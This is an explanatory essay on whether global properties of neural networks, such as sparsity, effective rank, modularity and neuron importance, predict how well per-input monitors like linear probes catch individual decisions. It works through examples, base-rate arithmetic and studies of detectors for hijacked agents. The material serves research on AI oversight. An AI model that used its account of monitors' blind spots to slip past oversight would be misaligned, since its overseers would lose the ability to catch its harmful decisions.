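# Global Representation Properties and Per-Input Monitorability

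## Global properties, monitors and the assumption that links them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. Engineers can learn very little by looking at the weights directly, so interpretability research tries to make networks easier to understand. Much of this research studies global properties, which are computed over an entire network or dataset. Examples include how many weights are zero, how many directions the network's internal states vary in, whether the network splits into modules, and which neurons matter most.

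A per-input monitor has the narrower job of returning a score or a flag for a single input, based on that input and the internal values it caused. For example, a company that runs a language model may want to know whether an incoming request is an attempt to write malware. Many researchers expect networks with the right global properties to be easier to inspect, and one might then expect them to be easier to monitor too.

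### A small network

An activation is the number a neuron produces on a given input or, for a whole layer, the vector of those numbers. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations depend on the input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a worked example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Here, the first layer of that network has the made-up weights 1, −1, 2 and −2. Each neuron in the layer multiplies the input by its weight and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's activations are therefore 3, 0, 6 and 0 on the input 3, and 0, 3, 0 and 6 on the input −3.

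Now let the first two neurons of the second layer each add up neurons 1 and 3, let the other two each add up neurons 2 and 4, and let the output add up the whole second layer. On the input 3 the second layer produces 9, 9, 0 and 0, and the output is 18. (The network computes six times the absolute value of its input. Nobody needs a network for that, but it is small enough to check by hand.)

Most current language models are transformers. They receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a starting vector called its embedding. In the small network, a layer receives only the output of the layer before it. A transformer layer reads from a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as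 the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. If the embedding is (1, 0), the first layer adds (0, 2) and the second adds (−1, 1), the stream ends at (0, 3). In real models, the vector has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. The axes of the stream have no special status, because one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same behaviour. Such a rotation can turn zeros into non-zeros, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count zeros in the stream.

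### Four global properties

**Sparsity** means that most entries of something are zero, and it matters a good deal what the something is. The usual count is L0, the number of nonzero entries of a vector or matrix:

$$\|v\|_0 = \#\{\, i : v_i \neq 0 \,\}$$

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's connections that are exactly zero. The small network has room for 24 connections and uses 16, so its weights have an L0 of 16 and a third of them are zero. Activation sparsity measures how few neurons are active on a typical input. On the input 3, four of the eight hidden neurons are active, so the activations have an L0 of 4.

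A network can have sparse activations without sparse weights. Every weight in the small network's first layer is nonzero, yet half of that layer is inactive on any input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and enforced a much milder activation sparsity, with 1 in 4 activations nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) constrained activations instead. In each of their model's MLP layers (the layers that process every token position separately), a gate keeps the 8 largest of 8,192 activations and sets the rest to zero. "Sparse" can also describe mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many sub-networks. Gao and colleagues class those as weight-dense, since almost all of their weights are nonzero.

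**Low rank**, applied to activations, means that they vary along few directions. To measure this, researchers run many inputs through the network, record a layer's activation vectors and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d give the variance along each of d perpendicular directions. The participation ratio turns them into one number:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

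The participation ratio equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and d when the variance is equal in every direction. For the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, the four neurons in the first layer of the small network give eigenvalues of 12.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, so the participation ratio is 15² / 162.5, or about 1.4.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of nonzero singular values. One extra, tiny eigenvalue raises the exact rank of a matrix by one but barely changes the ratio. The paper also shows that the usual estimate of the ratio is too low when data are scarce. Under simplifying assumptions, the reciprocal of the estimate is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the number of inputs, the number of recorded neurons and the true value. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000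 neurons, a true value of 500 would be estimated at about 250. Two models can therefore seem to differ in effective rank when only their sample sizes differ.

Different formulas can also give different results for the same data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compares the participation ratio with an entropy-based alternative that is more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues. "Low rank" may also refer to the weights. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses one participation ratio for activations and a separate one for weight matrices.

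**Modularity** is the degree to which a network splits into groups of neurons with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections between groups. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses roughly this definition. The hidden layers of the small network are perfectly modular because neurons 1 and 3 connect only to the first half of the second layer, and neurons 2 and 4 only to the other half. Real networks are rarely this modular, and researchers score them with graph-clustering measures such as the normalised cut.

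**Neuron importance scores** measure how much a neuron matters, usually through ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input and measuring how much the output changes. Setting neuron 3 to zero in the small network lowers the output by 12 on the input 3, by 4 on the input 1, and by nothing on −1 and −3, so its average importance over the four inputs is 4. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) points out that the effect of an ablation also depends on which other neurons are missing, and that some researchers therefore use Shapley values, which average a neuron's effect over different sets of other ablated neurons. Class selectivity, a related measure, is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class of inputs than to the rest.

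A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as the part that performs a given task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features, called latents, from a large dictionary.

### Monitors and how to score them

The simplest monitor that uses activations is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how one works on a prompt. The language model processes the prompt as usual, and the probe takes the activation vector x_j at each of the n token positions from one layer in the middle. It multiplies each vector by a learned weight vector w and averages the results:

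$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

The system flags the prompt if the score, after a fixed rescaling, exceeds a threshold. Training finds the w that best separates prompts labelled as attacks from harmless ones. The model already computes the activations, so running a probe adds almost no computation. This work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini against cyber-attack requests. The small network allows an even simpler probe, which gives the first-layer activations the weights 1, −1, 0 and 0. With a threshold of zero, it flags exactly the positive inputs.

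At any threshold, a monitor has a true-positive rate, the share of bad cases it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher than the harmless one in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

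Anyone who runs a monitor has to pick one threshold, usually based on how many cases people can review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work in which reviewers could look at only 2% of an AI system's runs, which limits how many false alarms are acceptable. Many studies therefore report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 1% of harmless cases, then measure the share of harmful cases it catches.

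Even a good figure on that measure can mislead when bad decisions are rare. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones with 1% false alarms. Out of 100,000 decisions, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 1,089 flags, of which 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, with π for the share of bad decisions,

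$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where precision is the share of flags that are right, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates.

The same arithmetic applies to real detectors, whose precision depends on how common bad cases are, even though their AUROC and true- and false-positive rates do not. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for language models that act through software tools and that an attacker may have taken over. One with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions contained an attack, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. They also audited eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, far more than in normal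 use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that catches 63% of failed runs at a 10% false-positive rate. If 1% of runs fail, only 6% of its flags would be correct.

### Monitorable by what, and for what

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". By this definition, monitorability depends on both the model and what the monitor can extract from it, so unlike sparsity, it is not a property of the network alone. In the paper's example, a model writes out everything relevant, but in French, which makes it unmonitorable to a monitor that knows no French.

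Their experiments mostly test monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, but they note that the framework extends to internal activations. On the same models, monitors that saw only the chain of thought performed much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, whose performance was middling.

Monitorability depends just as much on the target. A linear probe on the small network can detect whether the input is positive, but no linear probe on the first layer can detect whether it lies between 1 and 2. On positive inputs the probe's score is a straight-line function of the input, so a single threshold cannot separate that interval from the values on both sides of it. A monitor with two thresholds can. The network is the same in every case, and so are its sparsity, rank, modularity and importance scores.

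To compare models, Guan and colleagues multiply the monitor's true-positive rate by its true-negative rate, the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Flagging cases by coin flip would score 0.25. They chose this product because, unlike more familiar scores, it does not change when one model misbehaves more often than another. It is a sensible way to compare models but a poor guide to staffing a review team, since the monitor in the base-rate example scores 0.89 even though 92% of its flags are wrong.

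### The assumption

The assumption linking global properties to per-input monitoring is that when a network is simpler overall, its individual decisions are easier to read. For sparsity, the clearest statement of this is in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which announced its weight-sparse models. The researchers cut each neuron's connections from thousands to a few dozen, hoping to make the whole network "simpler, and easier to understand". In the same announcement, OpenAI calls this its central research bet and lists better oversight and early warning of unsafe behaviour among the things interpretability supports.

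*Seeing is Believing* (2023) and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) express a similar hope about modular networks, which divide into parts. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, extend the claim to single decisions. They write that "modularity and sparsity can provide significant gains in explainability", and that plotting which module handled which input almost always gives insight into the predictions. They also concede that the field lacks principled benchmarks for judging such plots. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, likewise say that routing between modules gives each input a traceable path. The link is looser for dimensionality. Chun and colleagues argue that tracking it across layers yields insights for AI safety, since linear probes on those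 layers can identify harmful content.

A network with fewer connections has fewer routes by which a given fact could have influenced the output, so a person tracing one decision has less to check. A probe, however, reads activations without tracing those routes. It works only if the activations contain the relevant fact in a form that its formula can pick up, and that may be as true of a densely connected network as of a sparse one. Even for a person, the benefit may be partial. Räuker and colleagues agree that sparse weights make the relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse, but they cite work on pruned networks that found no gain in the interpretability of individual neurons.

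Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one. One is whether people can understand a model's parts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe a neuron from the inputs that activate it most, then use only that description to guess which of 20 new examples would activate it. Neurons in their activation-sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 in a dense model with the same training performance. Random guessing would score 0.5. The difference between the models is large, but it concerns neurons, and the test did not include a monitor or a decision that anyone needed to catch.

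Testing whether a monitor can predict the decision is a separate task that requires labelled cases and an error rate. A probe can reliably flag malware requests even if nobody knows what its weight vector represents. Testing an explanation of why the model made its decision is harder still, because there is seldom a known right answer to compare it with. Guan and colleagues partly address this problem by changing one thing in a prompt, such as adding a hint. They then check whether the model's answers change and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced them.

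*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines these questions separately for a single language model. DiffusionGemma repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token after another, and it passes vectors as well as words between revisions. The study uses a global property of the architecture, opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as the length of the longest computation without a readable intermediate step. For a fully connected version of the small network, this depth is at most 9. If the vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the matching ordinary model. Engels and colleagues also found it harder to reconstruct how DiffusionGemma reaches its answers, yet monitors reading the two models' output did about equally well.

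The same study found that a handful of mostly readable tokens could replace the vectors with no loss of performance. With those tokens in place of the vectors, the depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's, which is consistent with the monitoring results, so this is not a plain case of a global number failing to predict monitoring.

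## What a global property can and cannot imply mathematically

Algebra alone can rule out some links between global properties and per-input monitoring and prove a few others. The remaining links depend on what training does to real networks, which only experiments can show.

### The same scores in different coordinates

Write a linear probe's score on an input as $w^\top h$, with h for the activations and w for the probe's weights. Now multiply every activation vector by a matrix A that has an inverse, and multiply the probe's weights by the transpose of that inverse, written $A^{-\top}$. The scores stay exactly the same:

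$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top (Ah) = w^\top A^{-1}A\,h = w^\top h$$

In a layer with two neurons, the probe (1, 2) gives an input with activations (3, 1) a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If A turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, 2h₂), the activations become (4, 2), the probe becomes (1, 0.5), and the score is still 4 + 1 = 5. The score stays the same for every input, so the AUROC and the error rates at any threshold do not change.

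Most global properties do change. An input with activations (0, 1) has one active neuron before the change of coordinates and two after it, at (1, 2). Neuron importance also changes. If the rest of the network uses only h₁, zeroing the second neuron has no effect in the original coordinates. In the new coordinates, the rest of the network computes h₁ as the first neuron minus half the second, so zeroing the second neuron moves the output from 3 to 4 on the first example.

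Whether effective rank changes depends on A. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and therefore the participation ratio. A stretch can change the ratio. Dividing each principal direction by its standard deviation gives all of them equal variance and raises the ratio to its maximum, d, while stretching one direction far enough pushes the ratio towards 1. The exact rank, however, stays the same under any invertible matrix.

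Two networks whose activations differ only by such a matrix therefore support exactly the same linear monitors, however different they look on these measures. At the last layer, models with identical outputs are generally related in this way. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give the same output scores on every input through a linear output layer. If their final hidden vectors have the same dimension and span the whole space, and both output matrices have full rank, exactly one invertible matrix converts one model's hidden vectors into the other's. So a model's behaviour determines what a linear probe on its last layer can read, but not how sparse that layer is or which of its neurons matter.

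### When a network can absorb the change

So far, A could be just a new notation for recorded activations. For the network itself to run in the new coordinates, the weights that produce h have to produce Ah instead, and the weights that take h as input have to undo A. Any invertible A works if h sits directly between two linear maps, but any other operation between them restricts the choice of A.

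*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that a ReLU layer can absorb only matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. It cannot absorb the matrix A above. For example, the ReLU turns the vectors (1, −2) and (−1, −1) into (1, 0) and (0, 0), so later layers can treat them differently. Applying A first turns the vectors into (−1, −4) and (−2, −2). The ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), and no later weights can separate them.

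Reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors never create or remove a zero, so the number of active neurons in a ReLU layer doesn't depend on how the neurons are ordered or scaled. Effective rank, however, can change under rescaling. Suppose we multiply the first-layer weights of neurons 1 and 3 by 10 in the small network from the previous section, and divide their outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, the same neurons are active on every input, and removing any one of them has the same effect as before, but the first layer's participation ratio falls from about 1.38 to 1.01.

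Godfrey and colleagues also tested the restriction on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. They also counted how many units in larger image networks matched a human concept. Rotating the axes reduced the count in a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows the layer, but not in two networks without that ReLU. Individual neurons may therefore be worth inspecting in some layers and not in others, even though a linear probe can work equally well in both.

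The residual stream of a transformer has much more freedom, since one can rotate it along with every matrix that touches it. *ARO* (2026) lists these as the embeddings, every layer and the output head. This works in most recent language models because they rescale the stream with RMSNorm before each block reads it. As *QuaRot* (2024) explains, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. The next weight matrix can then undo the rotation before any nonlinear step, and the block's output matrix can reapply it. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the average entry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. A LayerNorm model can therefore directly absorb only rotations that leave that direction fixed.

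*La RoSA* (2025) uses this freedom to rotate activations so that more of them can be set to zero, which makes the model run faster. The rotation itself does not change the output, so a gain in sparsity that comes from it cannot reflect a simpler computation.

The table shows what stays the same under each kind of change, provided that the probe changes along with the activations.

| | Reordering and positive rescaling | Rotation | Any invertible matrix |
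|---|---|---|---|
| Where a network can absorb it | ReLU layer | Residual stream with RMSNorm | Between two linear maps |
| Linear probe's scores | Same | Same | Same |
| Exact rank | Same | Same | Same |
| Participation ratio | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Activation and weight sparsity | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Modularity, counted by connections | Same | Can change | Can change |
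| Importance by ablation | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Importance by raw weight gradients | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The last row concerns a common shortcut, in which engineers measure how steeply the model's error changes with a component's weights, instead of removing the component, and treat a steep gradient as a sign of importance. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that this measure can be arbitrary for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. A head compares positions by multiplying the results of two weight matrices, called the query and the key. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the product unchanged, but halves the query's gradient and doubles the key's. By choosing a different factor for each head, one can produce any ranking of the heads without changing any prediction,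 as long as no gradient is zero.

In 66 tests on text classifiers, Kim found that the top three heads before such a change and the top three after it typically had only one head in common. In one model, the two rankings disagreed on 4 of the 22 heads to remove, and the resulting networks scored 50.92% and 94.84%. Scoring each head by the measured effect of removing it led to the same decisions before and after the change in every test.

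A monitor can have the same flaw if its design relies on a number that depends on the coordinates. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) rotated the residual streams of five language models and examined a score for whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The score depends on how many directions of the passage's activations are kept. The method chooses this number by shuffling each coordinate's values separately and keeping the leading directions whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's variance, which depends on the axes. In the median comparison, rotation changed the number of directions for 79% of passages and reversed 26% of the decisions.

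Rerunning the method with new random shuffles and no rotation reversed none of 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores, built from inner products between activation vectors, changed by less than one part in ten million and separated the passages about as well. The instability therefore came from a flaw in one monitor's design, since the models had not changed in any way that mattered.

### Variance is not relevance

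Effective rank describes where the activations vary, and the fact that a monitor needs may lie elsewhere. Suppose a layer has two directions. The activation along the first, h₁, has variance 100. Along the second, h₂ is either +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, plus normally distributed noise with variance 0.01. The two are independent. The variance of h₂ is then 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, so the first direction holds 99.7% of the total. The participation ratio is

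$$\frac{(100 + 0.26)^2}{100^2 + 0.26^2} \approx 1.005$$

By this measure, the layer is almost one-dimensional. If the label is whether h₂ started from +0.5 or −0.5, a probe that reads only h₂ is nearly perfect. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a mistake requires noise of at least five standard deviations towards the other value, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. If the label is instead a coin flip independent of h, every probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

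The covariance matrix, the sparsity, the weights and anything else one could compute without labels are the same in both cases. A number computed without labels therefore cannot guarantee that a probe will work for an arbitrary target.

Unlike a coin flip, some facts about a model's decisions are always available to a monitor, because the model computes them itself. For example, a language model's score for each possible next token is a linear function of the vector that its output matrix multiplies, so a probe on that vector can reproduce the score whatever the network's sparsity or rank. But people who run monitors usually want to know other facts, such as whether the answer is wrong or whether the user intends harm. The network may not represent these facts at all, or may represent them weakly, as in GPT-2, where researchers have measured an error signal in low-variance directions.

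Some monitoring systems compress activations to their leading principal components, the directions with the most variance, before training a classifier. In the example above, keeping one component retains 99.7% of the variance but discards all information about the label. Tembine (2026), in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, proves a general version of this result, in which compression keeps more than 99.9999% of the variance and no information about the label. The best classifier on the compressed activations then gives the same answer for every input, and its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100% if one class is common enough.

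The proof assumes the worst case, in which the underlying coordinates are independent and the label depends only on discarded ones. It does not show that real activations have this structure. One of the paper's remedies is to give examples of the rare class extra weight when computing the covariance. That requires labels, so the weighted covariance is no longer a property of the activations alone.

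### Averages and rare cases

Global properties also average over inputs, while monitors mostly exist for unusual ones. Suppose a model errs on 1% of inputs, and someone proposes a circuit to explain its decisions. The circuit gives the same answer as the model on 99% of the inputs the model gets right, but on only 15% of its errors. Out of 10,000 inputs, the circuit matches the model on 9,801 of 9,900 correct answers and 15 of 100 errors. Overall agreement is 98.2%, yet the circuit fails to reproduce 85 of the 100 decisions that a monitor for errors is there to catch. (These numbers are invented, but researchers have also checked real circuits on a model's errors.)

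One can work out when an average does guarantee something about rare cases. If F is the overall agreement and π the share of errors, then even if every disagreement falls on an error,

$$\text{agreement on errors} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-F}{\pi}$$

With π = 1% and F = 98.2%, the right-hand side is negative, so the overall agreement doesn't guarantee any agreement on errors. Guaranteeing 90% agreement on errors would require 99.9% overall agreement, and this requirement rises as errors become rarer.

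A circuit that explains errors badly can still be useful for detecting them. Flagging every input on which this circuit and the model disagree would catch 85 of the 100 errors and falsely flag 99 correct cases, or 1% of them. A different circuit might agree with the model on 98.2% of both correct answers and errors. Its overall agreement would be the same, but the same rule would catch only about 2 errors. Overall agreement therefore doesn't determine whether a circuit explains the errors or whether its disagreements reveal them.

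Sparsity and importance scores have the same weakness. A network with an average of 100 active neurons might have 50 active on 99% of inputs and 5,050 on the rest. A neuron that changes the output by 50 on one input in 1,000, and has no effect on the others, has an average importance of 0.05. It would rank below a neuron that changes every output by 0.1, even if that one input is an attack.

### Links that do hold

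Exact rank strictly limits the scores a linear monitor can produce. If the rows of a matrix H are the activation vectors of n inputs, a linear probe with weight vector w gives those inputs the scores Hw, a linear combination of the columns of H. If H has rank r, every probe's scores are therefore a linear combination of the same r linearly independent lists of scores. The first layer of the small network has four neurons but rank 2, and every probe's score on it is a multiple of the input's positive part plus a multiple of its negative part.

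A monitor can be useful without being exactly independent of all the others, which loosens the limit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many neurons a layer needs for linear probes to recover m features approximately, when at most k of them are present in any one input. The other features present interfere with each probe, but if each adds at most ε/k, the total error stays below about ε. They prove that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough, so the number of readable features can grow exponentially with the size of the layer.

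They also prove that linear probes need nearly that many neurons, while nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k). With a million features and ten present at a time, that is roughly 1,400 neurons for linear probes and 115 for nonlinear decoding, ignoring constant factors. Sparsity helps a monitor here because inputs with fewer features produce less interference. But k counts the features in an input, and a network can represent those few features with dense activations.

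Higher effective rank may also help a monitor, which would be evidence against treating low rank as a sign that a representation is easy to inspect. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) starts from Cover's theorem, which implies that a linear classifier can fit its training data better when its input has higher rank. The paper measures effective rank in 110 image models trained without labels. Among models trained with the same method, higher rank generally went with more accurate linear classifiers, even on datasets the models had not been trained on. The paper calls high rank "only a necessary condition" and warns against using it to compare different training methods. Its accuracy figures are averages over ordinary image classes, so they do not settle how well a monitor would do on rare failures.

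If two inputs produce identical activations at a layer, any monitor that reads only that layer must give them the same score, no matter how complex the monitor is. The small network's output is 18 for both 3 and −3, so a monitor on the output cannot detect the sign, although a probe on the first layer can. Modularity can create the same problem. The half of the second layer that reads neurons 2 and 4 is zero for every positive input, so a monitor placed there cannot distinguish 1 from 3.

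The strongest mathematical argument for sparsity is that it can reduce the number of labelled examples a monitor needs. If a concept is encoded in k of a layer's d coordinates, a good probe needs only k nonzero weights. L1 regularisation favours such probes because it penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) shows that, for a linear classifier trained by logistic regression with this penalty, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

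Garg and colleagues review a classical result that around k log(d/k) suitable measurements are enough to recover a list of d numbers when only k of them are nonzero. The weights of a sparse probe form such a list, so the result suggests how many random inputs are needed to recover the probe in the idealised case where each input comes with an exact score. For k = 5 and d = 8,192, the number is about 37, ignoring constants, compared with 8,192 for a probe that may use every neuron. Real labels are noisy and usually binary, so a real monitor would need more.

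The reduction in training examples depends on how the probe is trained. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Ng proves that a classifier trained this way makes the same predictions whether or not all the data is rotated first. The classifier therefore cannot benefit from a concept being encoded in a single neuron, because a rotation could spread that concept over every neuron without changing the predictions. In the worst case, any training method with this invariance needs a number of examples proportional to d, even if a single coordinate determines the label.

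Ng also compared the two penalties on synthetic data with one relevant feature and 100 training examples. With 1,000 total features, the error rate stayed very low under L1 but approached 50% under L2, which is the error rate of random guessing. Researchers have since tested whether sparse features give real monitors a similar advantage.

Sparse activations do not guarantee that a concept is concentrated in a few neurons. In the activation-sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, different malware requests might activate entirely different sets of eight neurons, and a probe would then need weights on thousands of neurons to detect them all.

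The invariance argument shows that a matching probe exists in the new coordinates, but regularised training may not find it. In the two-direction example, a probe that gives the two classes average scores of +5 and −5 needs a weight of 10 on h₂, which gives a squared penalty of 100. Stretching h₂ tenfold reduces both the required weight and the penalty to 1, and raises the participation ratio from about 1.005 to 1.49. With few labels and a strong penalty, a probe could therefore succeed in one version and fail in the other, although both contain the same information. A rotation can change the result for an L1 probe but not for an L2 probe.

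Reading neurons one at a time depends even more on the coordinates, and much of the case for sparsity and modularity also depends on them. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) treats both properties as ways to keep the information relevant to a prediction and discard the rest, not as basic marks of interpretability. On that view, a sparse network is easier to interpret only if it has kept the relevant information.

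### What experiments can test

A global property computed without labels cannot guarantee that a monitor will work for every target. A monitor also cannot recover a distinction that the layer it reads has erased. Low exact rank, unlike low effective rank, rules out large sets of independent linear scores.

Global properties and monitoring may still be related in practice. The invariance argument compares networks that compute the same function in different coordinates, but training for sparsity can change the function and the information the network keeps. It might give an important concept its own neuron or remove a weak signal that a monitor needed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the broader assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

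If sparsity helps by concentrating concepts in a few neurons, its advantage should be largest when labels are scarce and the probe uses an L1 penalty, and it should shrink as labels are added. Applying a random rotation to the recorded activations before training the probe would test this explanation. The rotation should remove any advantage that comes from the neuron axes, so any advantage that remains must come from something else, such as a difference in what the network represents.

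It is not even clear whether lower effective rank makes monitors better or worse. If low rank makes a network simple, monitors should improve as rank falls, but the results of Garrido and colleagues suggest that they get worse. A fair test would compare models trained in the same way, estimate rank from equal numbers of inputs and use the same target throughout. For circuits and importance scores, researchers would need to report results separately for ordinary inputs and for the rare decisions that the monitor has to catch.

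## Experiments that train networks to be sparse

Researchers have imposed sparsity on weights, activations, attention and final layers, and measured circuit size, the accuracy of neuron descriptions or people's ability to guess a model's output. None of the experiments in this section trained a monitor and measured its error rates on individual decisions, although a few tested something similar.

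### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the most ambitious attempt in November 2025. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code, most with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The matrices started dense, and the limit tightened gradually, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. At that level, a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns keeps about 4,200 of its 4.2 million entries. A neuron with so few connections can use only a few residual channels, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads, processes or writes them.

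To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They gave every node (a neuron, attention channel or connection point to the residual stream) a switch, then optimised the switches to keep the task loss low with few nodes on. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data.

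Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Enlarging a model while holding its number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and made its circuits smaller.

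Gao and colleagues write that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". It is an even less direct proxy for monitorability, because each switch has one setting for all of a task's prompts. They described the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent" when they announced the work. A circuit can therefore meet its target on average and still fail on some prompts. If it assigns the correct token a probability of 99% on 19 prompts out of 20, it can assign the correct token only 6% on the twentieth and still have an average loss of 0.15.

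The search also rewards correct answers, regardless of what the full model would have answered. Zhang (2026) points out in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that a circuit trained on correct labels is rewarded for correcting the model's mistakes. A monitor for errors would have to catch exactly those mistakes.

### The bracket-counting circuit

The team also worked out by hand how the models perform three of the tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple. Each task took about a day of a researcher's time. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect a quotation mark and identify its kind. An attention head in a later layer finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

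The bracket-counting circuit is more complicated and more informative. The model sees an unfinished Python list and has to close it with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. It does so in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which mark that position.
2. An attention head adds up these marks. Most heads give some positions more weight than others, but this one weights all positions about equally, so it computes the average of the marks over the text so far. It writes the result to a single residual channel as an estimate of nesting depth.
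3. A second head compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is high enough, the head pushes the model towards the double bracket.

Counting brackets by averaging over tokens can give the wrong answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list then runs on to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly choose a single bracket. The opposite error should occur if a comment with two stray opening brackets comes before a flat list, because three opening brackets in 15 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above the threshold.

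Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and both held. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with a double bracket. On long nested lists, the unpruned model failed to choose the double bracket, and these failures varied with the strength of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

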